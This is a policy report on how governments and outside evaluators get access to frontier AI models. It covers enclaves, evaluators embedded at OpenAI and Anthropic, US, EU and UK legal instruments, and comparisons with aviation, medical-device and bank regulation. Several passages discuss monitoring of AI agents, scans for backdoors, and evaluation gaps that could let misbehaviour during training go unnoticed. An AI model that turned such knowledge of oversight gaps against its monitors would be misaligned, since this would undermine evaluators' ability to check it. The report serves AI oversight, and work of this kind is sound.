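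Charnock and colleagues also think that enclaves and similar tools need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. For a frontier model, the protection has to cover many processors and the links between them, so the small slowdown that Cai and colleagues measured on one processor may not hold there.

Enclaves would suit an agency like NNSA, whose questions are too sensitive to show a vendor. But classified questions remain classified when encrypted, so the agency would still need an approved machine, and security officers might reasonably distrust an enclave in a vendor's building. Putting a sealed copy of the model on a government machine would protect the questions better but leave the weights less secure.

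### Evaluators inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models to test before release, using their own methods. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedding evaluators with the same access as employees, who would use the vendor's computers and see tests, training records and internal discussions that they couldn't get through an API.

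METR and Redwood tried a version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, and the pair examined the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. Reuters reports that they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed there. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Both said they expected more openness in future.

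Anthropic's arrangement with the six METR employees, announced on 15 October, goes further. They have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. CNA describes three tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest.

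| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio is on the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

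Anthropic used its redaction rights in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the "narrowly defined" redactions announced three weeks earlier. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible for a report on how to speed up AI research.

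METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Outside experts can't offer a different reading of evidence they haven't seen, and the freedom to publish a conclusion is less useful when readers can't check the reasons for it.

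### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 22 September the company set out four areas for them to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models.

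OpenAI's terms for METR, Apollo and Transluce differ widely. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and sets its own priorities within that run. It will use training transcripts, monitoring records and replies sampled from snapshots of the model. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and snapshots, training data, and computing power for its own tests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

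OpenAI describes only Goodfire's task as analysing model internals. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Embedding evaluators at a company doesn't automatically give them white-box access. METR's work at OpenAI relies on sampling the model and reading records, and at Anthropic it can't see the architecture. Compared with API users, these teams mostly gain context, such as what happened during training and what the company already knew. A government that needs probes or backdoor scans would have to ask for them separately.

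Critics have focused on the limits to that context. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, which is harder when the company chooses the employees.

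OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, and in many cases it approves the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

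In a reply also carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

The publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

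Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement OpenAI signed in September, but not Altman's earlier pledge. That seems right, since someone limited to pre-approved contacts and without Slack doesn't have employee-like access. Giving six people access for four months is still far more than the week evaluators have often had.

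### Independence, headcount and money

The vendors choose who assesses them, and they have few candidates. The industry's Frontier Model Forum (2025) noted that few outside organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if a habit of thought makes it miss something at one company, it may well miss the same thing at the other.

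Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold the company's equity or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that test fairly well. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and tokens. In August METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so no single vendor could ruin it by withholding fees.

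METR depends on vendors for access, because an embedded evaluator without access has nothing to assess. Vendors grant that access voluntarily, so a vendor that disliked a report could decline to renew it without breaking any rule. An evaluator might soften its findings to avoid that, perhaps without noticing. A contract that guaranteed access for two years, whatever the findings, would help more than paying evaluators from a common fund, which would leave them dependent on vendors for access.

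Vendors have some reason to keep control of the devices. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models in the first and probed METR's public systems in the second. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Headcount may limit these teams as much as their terms do. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If all six did nothing but read transcripts, at 50 a day each, they would read 6,000 in 20 working days. They would then have a 45% chance of finding a fault that appears in one transcript in 10,000, assuming they picked transcripts at random and recognised the fault when they saw it.

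Good filters would improve those odds, and evaluators can have AI agents do much of the reading. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack used agents because they had too much material, but warned that the agents had much worse judgement than people. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six people can thoroughly investigate a few specific claims, which is how Apollo has framed its work at OpenAI, but they can't vouch for the whole company.

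### If the embedded staff were officials

Government officials could read and act on evidence that the public can't see. Redactions would matter less, since an official who had seen the material Anthropic removed from METR's report could brief a minister or a procurement office on it. The Trade Secrets Act would already forbid American officials to disclose it without authorization. Staff interviews would change too, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal official about government business is a crime in the United States, while misleading METR generally isn't. Employees might be more careful with officials, and some would say less.

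The public might also learn less. METR's standing depends on what it publishes, while an agency can keep an unwelcome finding to itself, especially if its own government is a large customer of the vendor. A defence official inside OpenAI, for example, would be examining a supplier the department already relies on. Foreign customers might also object to American officials working in a company that handles their data, so the rule that keeps customer data off limits would matter more than it does for METR.

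Officials without legal powers would have access only with the vendor's permission, on the same terms as METR. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but those inspectors don't need the bank's permission to be there. Officials using a vendor-issued laptop should also assume that the vendor can read every prompt, so they would have to run classified questions elsewhere, on a classified network or in an enclave.

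At an assumed $250,000 a year per official, six-person teams at four vendors would cost $6 million of CAISI's $10 million budget. Hiring might be even harder than funding the teams, since METR wants the same people and raised about seven times that budget in six months.

A government could get part of the benefit sooner by asking for the private versions of reports that already exist. OpenAI has METR and Redwood's 61-page report, for example, and a large buyer could require access to such reports in its contract. Its officials would then see the evidence behind the public summary without first having to find six specialists, though they would still rely on questions that someone else chose and the vendor agreed to.

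## The agreements and laws that set the terms of access

Officials can test a closed model only if its vendor agrees or the law requires the vendor to cooperate. American and British testers rely on vendors agreeing. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order access to general-purpose models on the EU market and fine vendors that refuse.

| Instrument | Access it provides | Weights named? | If the vendor refuses |
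|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (2024, renegotiated by May 2026) | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Not in the announcements | No announced penalty |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Certain models for up to 30 days, if the developer offers them | No | Nothing under the order |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | None for the government; companies work with outside auditors | No | Nothing |
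| Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate bill, 2025) | Weights, code, training data and more, on request | Yes | A ban on deployment and at least $1 million a day in fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | APIs or further technical means, including source code | No | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators | Left open | Possible breach of the AI Act |
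| UK AISI's arrangements | Whatever the vendor agrees to | Depends on the vendor | Nothing |

### The CAISI agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was first called, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Under these, NIST would "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST announced that it had renegotiated the older ones to match directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

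When a vendor signs an agreement with CAISI, evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's own staff in testing its model. The outside evaluators also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

NIST's announcement describes the agreements without giving their text, so outsiders can't tell whether "access" could include weights. CAISI's published work suggests that in practice access has meant queries with some safeguards switched off, since CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs in July 2026. The announcement mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model or ends its agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements also left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

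### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of arrangements for testing frontier models. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI.

The order told these agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help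 choose those partners.

Because the threshold concerns hacking, a model that was dangerous only in biology wouldn't qualify. The process also depends on the developer coming forward. If the developer doesn't, the NSA may have nothing to test until the model is on sale.

The word "weights" doesn't appear in the order. Access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", which cover most of the vendors' objections about theft and trade secrets described earlier. The word "use" could matter a great deal to vendors because the NSA has its own reasons to want a strong hacking model, and a developer might want a promise that the agency would only test the model. The order leaves such details to a separate framework.

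The order also cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer can therefore refuse without breaking the order. But if an official mishandled its model, the developer couldn't sue under the order and would have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act or any agreement it had signed.

An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a review that used the whole period would just meet the EU code's minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. But the American 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer a week.

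The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Because the benchmark is classified, no outside expert could catch a mistake. The federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or those run by MITRE, as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable. If the centres had to assess every model, however, they would have to share the same 30 days, whereas they could check the benchmark in advance.

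### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to companies at a meeting on 4 August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to work partly from memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September. The White House still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

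Public knowledge of the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither clearly (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026). The government can download open-weight models once they are public, so leaving them out is convenient. But nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

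The same sources gave the only reported terms on custody. During the 30 days, the models would sit in high-security environments, few employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. This suggests the government would hold a copy, but it could also describe a vendor's own secure servers. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Evaluators would then be more likely to test the model people will use, but they would not see the training snapshots that Apollo wants them to see.

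By September, companies still didn't know who would review their models, how to approach the government, or exactly which models counted as frontier models. One source told Axios that officials' definition amounted to saying that developers know when they are making one.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), twenty-eight organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that early access could give the government power to deny or restrict public access to a model, and that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

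The order formally gives the government no such power over releases, but a developer that refuses to take part may still face consequences. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the Pentagon's designation of the same company as a supply chain risk showed how a dispute with the government can hurt a developer. Developers that sell to federal agencies therefore have good reason to take part, even though the order is voluntary.

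### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and a board committee receives the reports.

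None of this gives the government access to a model. The accord establishes no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will develop standards among themselves. The audit is also narrower than a full evaluation. The auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring catches hacking attempts without learning how capable the model is or accessing its weights. Under the published commitments, the auditor's reports go to the board, so officials would need another agreement to read them.

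The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

### CAISSI in November 2026

The agency that holds the American testing agreements had lost two directors by the autumn. The first was hired in April and fired within days, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, and the June order relies on existing appropriations.

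CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. In late October, Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, through a partnership with the centre, but a benchmark is a set of questions, not an official finding about a particular model. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which supplied much of the evidence in earlier sections, date from before the halt.

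Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October The Information reported that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

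Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down unwelcome findings in deference to the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which OpenAI has also asked policymakers to provide. Both could happen. The move also affects who might learn vendors' secrets, because agreements negotiated with a technical agency would now involve people who answer to the president's staff. Unless the agreements limit who may see test results, companies have reason to offer less access.

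### A bill that would reach the weights

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part if they used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. On request, a developer would have to hand over materials needed for the programme, which could include the code, the training data, the weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its architecture and training.

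A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy the model in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition of "deploy" includes open-source release, so the bill would cover the models that the 2026 framework leaves out. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. For a vendor whose new model brought in $500 million a month, as in the earlier example, that minimum would be about 6% of the model's revenue. A court could impose more, but some vendors might prefer paying the minimum to giving up their weights.

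The programme would run classified tests, including attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expected in real use, and "blind model evaluations". Each developer would get a formal report. The Energy Department would send Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days. The programme would have to develop options up to and including nationalisation.

With the weights and the training data, the department could in principle run every assessment in this report. But the bill contains no rules on how the department must store them, who may use them, or when it must delete them. The executive order promises vendors confidentiality and protection from insiders but gives officials no right to the model. A vendor could fairly object to the bill's lack of safeguards, and Congress could meet much of that objection by adding the order's protections and RAND's security levels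 to the bill.

The bill's prospects are poor for now. The latest action listed on wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Blumenthal could reintroduce it from a stronger position. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the incoming leaders have promised substantial AI oversight, but its form is unclear, and some future committee chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI.

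### The European Union

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information a provider has supplied isn't enough to judge its compliance with the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations.

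Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can request access to a model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fine for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Before a request is made, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and most arguments about the depth of access may take place there. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

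Source code alone would be of little use, because a language model's code without its weights is what Cen and Alur call the skeleton. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is more useful. It plausibly covers reading activations or fine-tuning a copy on the provider's machines, since the provider would keep the weights and the Commission would get only the computations it needed. A demand for a copy of the weights would be harder to defend as "appropriate" if the Commission could answer the same question through remote access. The Act also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code.

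Article 92 lets the Commission investigate models already on the market but gives it no general right to test them before release. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, which could give the Commission a reason to use Article 92. The American framework has no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' sources.

Under the Code of Practice, signatories promise "appropriate" access only to outside evaluators, whom they normally choose themselves. The code gives the Commission's own staff no additional right to access the model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still evaluate its most powerful models under the Act and show compliance another way. If a signatory gave its evaluators too little access, the Commission could treat that as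 evidence of a breach, though the code's vague wording would make the case hard to prove.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory right of access to any model, so a developer could lawfully refuse it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to government testing before release, and the institute has since worked through voluntary arrangements with individual companies.

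Testing by agreement has still produced a lot, including the published tests of Astra described earlier. American testers with similar arrangements and about an eighth of the budget have published nothing for months, so money and willingness to publish seem to matter more now than the legal basis. But agreements are weak when a vendor changes its mind, as Anthropic did when it halted outside cyber evaluations last summer. The British government could complain but had no power to order the tests to continue.

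### What the published terms leave open

No published agreement, law or order in force specifies who has custody of a model during a test. "Access" in the American order could mean an API key, a remote interface to the activations, or a drive containing the weights. Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify custody either.

They also don't establish what happens to test copies afterwards. The 30-day limit in the American order applies to access before release, and the order has no rule on deleting a copy after that period. A version fine-tuned to remove refusals would be the most dangerous copy to leave on a government server. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems full of sensitive details about models could become targets. But an agency that deletes everything can't repeat a test after an incident or check whether the vendor has since changed the model. Keeping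 a sealed copy at the vendor's site, as suggested earlier for checking past answers, would serve both sides better than an unlimited right to keep the weights or immediate deletion.

Anthropic disclosed its right to redact METR's findings, but the public doesn't know whether vendors have a similar right over CAISI's reports. Under the executive order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered frontier models where appropriate, but it gives those users no right to see how the models did in the government's tests.

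## How aviation, medical device and bank regulators inspect proprietary software

American regulators have inspected proprietary software for decades, under laws that settle much of what the AI agreements leave open. Officials can legally get access to an aircraft maker's flight-control code, a medical pump maker's firmware and a bank's risk models, all of which are valuable to rivals. They seldom read much of the code themselves and mostly check the company's own evidence, often on its premises.

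### Aircraft software and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before airlines can fly it. Its regulations require the manufacturer to allow any inspection or test the agency needs. For software, manufacturers normally show compliance by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. The standard sorts software into five levels according to the harm a failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, must meet 71 objectives. Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, must meet 26, and Level E software has none to meet.

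Many of the objectives concern traceability. At the higher levels, developers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and the code back to the requirements, so a reviewer can pick any line and ask why it is there. Someone planting a backdoor would have to hide it in code with a legitimate purpose or falsify the paperwork.

Developers also have to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If a program sounds an alarm only when three conditions are all true, four of the eight possible combinations are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with a single condition false. For n conditions of this kind, it takes n + 1 tests instead of 2^n, so ten conditions need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

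Aviation reviewers normally examine the software record at four stages: when the plans are ready, partway through development, partway through testing, and at the end. The manufacturer must send the FAA only a few documents, chiefly the plan, a final summary and an index that identifies the exact version of the software. The rest of the record, including the source code, can stay with the company, where reviewers read samples of it, so the FAA seldom holds a copy that could leak. Inspectors can also use the index to check that an aircraft has the approved version.

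The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, and the law lets it delegate the work to private individuals, including the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when the FAA was reviewing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them. These employees could see more inside Boeing than any embedded evaluator can at an AI company, but Boeing paid their salaries.

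### How delegated review missed a change to the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a new automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed it to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

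The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing a change to MCAS, flight control software on the 737 MAX. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they had not. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

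Reading the source code would probably not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. The software did what Boeing's requirements specified, so a reviewer comparing the two would have found a match. The faults were in the requirements and in Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test and didn't report it.

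An AI evaluator could miss a change in the same way. Anthropic's one-line addition to Claude Code's system prompt was far less serious, but it also altered a product that people had already tested. Access to the weights wouldn't have revealed it. Evaluators need vendors to report such changes, with some penalty for those that don't.

In 2020 Congress required aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees may act on the agency's behalf. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

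### Medical devices and the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes the software documents that companies should submit. The guidance isn't binding, but companies that don't follow it must meet the underlying regulations another way.

The FDA requires more documentation of a medical device's software if a fault would probably risk death or serious injury. In a webinar, FDA officials put a forehead thermometer at the basic documentation level and a hospital ventilator at the enhanced level. Companies have to judge this risk as if the device had no safety features. The same reasoning applies to testing an AI model with its safety classifiers off.

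| Document | Basic level | Enhanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Software description, risk file, requirements and architecture diagrams | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design of how the software works | Kept by the company | Yes |
| Tests | Summary of all tests, with full results for the whole system | Also full results for individual parts and how they fit together |
| Version history and list of known bugs | Yes | Yes |
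| Source code | Not listed | Not listed |

A company using machine learning should also explain what data it trained the model on, where the data came from, and how it addressed bias. The company must end its version history with the version it will sell, list any differences between that version and the tested one, and assess whether they matter. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes, so the company can make them without a new application. An AI vendor and a government buyer could write a similar plan into their contract.

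Source code isn't among the documents the FDA asks device makers to submit, but the agency can request more information during a review. It showed its clearest interest in code with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps in five years, and companies issued 87 recalls. A fault in one pump sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two zeros, which could multiply a dose by ten.

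The FDA offered to examine the code of new or changed pumps before formal review. Its experts would use static analysis, in which a computer searches source code for signs of errors without running the program. FDA researchers say this adds to the usual evidence because a pump can contain more than 100,000 lines of code, and current methods can comprehensively test only the simplest systems. They also say that checking how the company developed the software gives "only indirect insight" into the result. The FDA's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers* made the analysis voluntary, but the agency warned that it might withhold clearance of a pump until it had inspected the factory.

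Under the U.S. Code, inspections of device factories extend to records, files, papers, processes and controls that bear on whether the product is lawful. That wording could plausibly cover source code kept at the site. Congress widened the scope from "restricted devices" to all devices in 2022, according to the Code's amendment notes. If a company delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the law treats its products as adulterated, according to FDA guidance, and selling adulterated devices is illegal. An AI vendor that cancels a CAISSI test faces no comparable consequence.

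The law keeps most financial, sales and personnel data out of medical device inspections and makes it an offence to reveal trade secrets learned from them. New quality rules that took effect on 2 February 2026 removed an exemption for companies' internal audit reports, so inspectors can now read them. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be its own safety test results, which evaluators usually see only in the form the company chooses.

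### Bank models and resident examiners

Banks use statistical models to set loan prices and estimate losses. Many buy these models from vendors that keep the workings secret, so a bank, like a government office with an API account, may be able to run a model without seeing how it works. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the problem. The Federal Reserve's version was known as SR 11-7.

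The OCC (2011) told banks to require vendors to explain a model's design, supply test results and disclose its limits. Where a bank couldn't see the code, it might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which only require querying the model. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes an input slightly and checks that the output moves by a reasonable amount. If a 1% fall in an applicant's income raises the estimated chance of default from 2% to 9%, the model is probably unstable. In benchmarking, the bank compares the model's answers with another model's.

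Banks also compare forecasts with what later happens. If a model predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is about 17, so 400 defaults would be strong evidence that either the model or the assumption of independence is wrong. Independence can fail because a recession hits many borrowers at once. AI evaluators can make the same comparison for ordinary work such as fuel estimates. They can't do it for help with a biological weapon, because they would need to observe the outcome they want to prevent.

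The 2011 guidance also advised banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to plan for losing a vendor. Such planning could also have helped the Pentagon, which later ordered its staff to stop using Claude.

Regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still advises banks to understand and validate vendor models, and acknowledges that they may not receive the code, data or method. The new guidance is expected to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that doesn't follow it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

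The new guidance covers older kinds of AI but excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banking, the sector with the most practice in testing models it can't see inside, therefore has no specific rules for these systems so far. A bank that uses GPT-6 Astra to summarise loan applications has only its general risk practices to go by. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

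Bank examiners' powers don't depend on the guidance. The largest American banks have government examiners assigned to them all year, many of whom work in the banks' offices. The law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Apollo, by contrast, can interview only the employees OpenAI has approved. The Bank Service Company Act also lets regulators examine firms that perform certain services for a bank, as if the bank did the work itself. It is less clear whether selling a bank access to a language model would count as one of those services.

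Federal law exempts bank examination reports from public records requests, and agencies restrict who may see them. A bank can show regulators legally privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else. Anthropic keeps privileged material from METR's embedded staff, and a similar law for AI evaluators might make that restriction unnecessary.

Examiners can still miss a faulty model. In January 2012 a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase adopted a new way of calculating value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates:

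(new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

Instead, it divided by their sum:

(new − old) / (new + old)

A spreadsheet error in JPMorgan's new risk model halved its estimate of market volatility. The trading unit that used the model went on to lose about $6 billion, though bad trading decisions mattered more than the spreadsheet. Dozens of examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worked at the bank. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that JPMorgan had told the agency the new model would sharply lower the risk estimate, and that the agency didn't follow up.

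### Huawei: inspectors with the source code

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where inspectors could examine the source code of equipment it sold to British telecoms operators. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who held British security clearances. An oversight board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on their work from 2015, and outside auditors checked the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The code stayed on Huawei's premises, which protected its secrets well.

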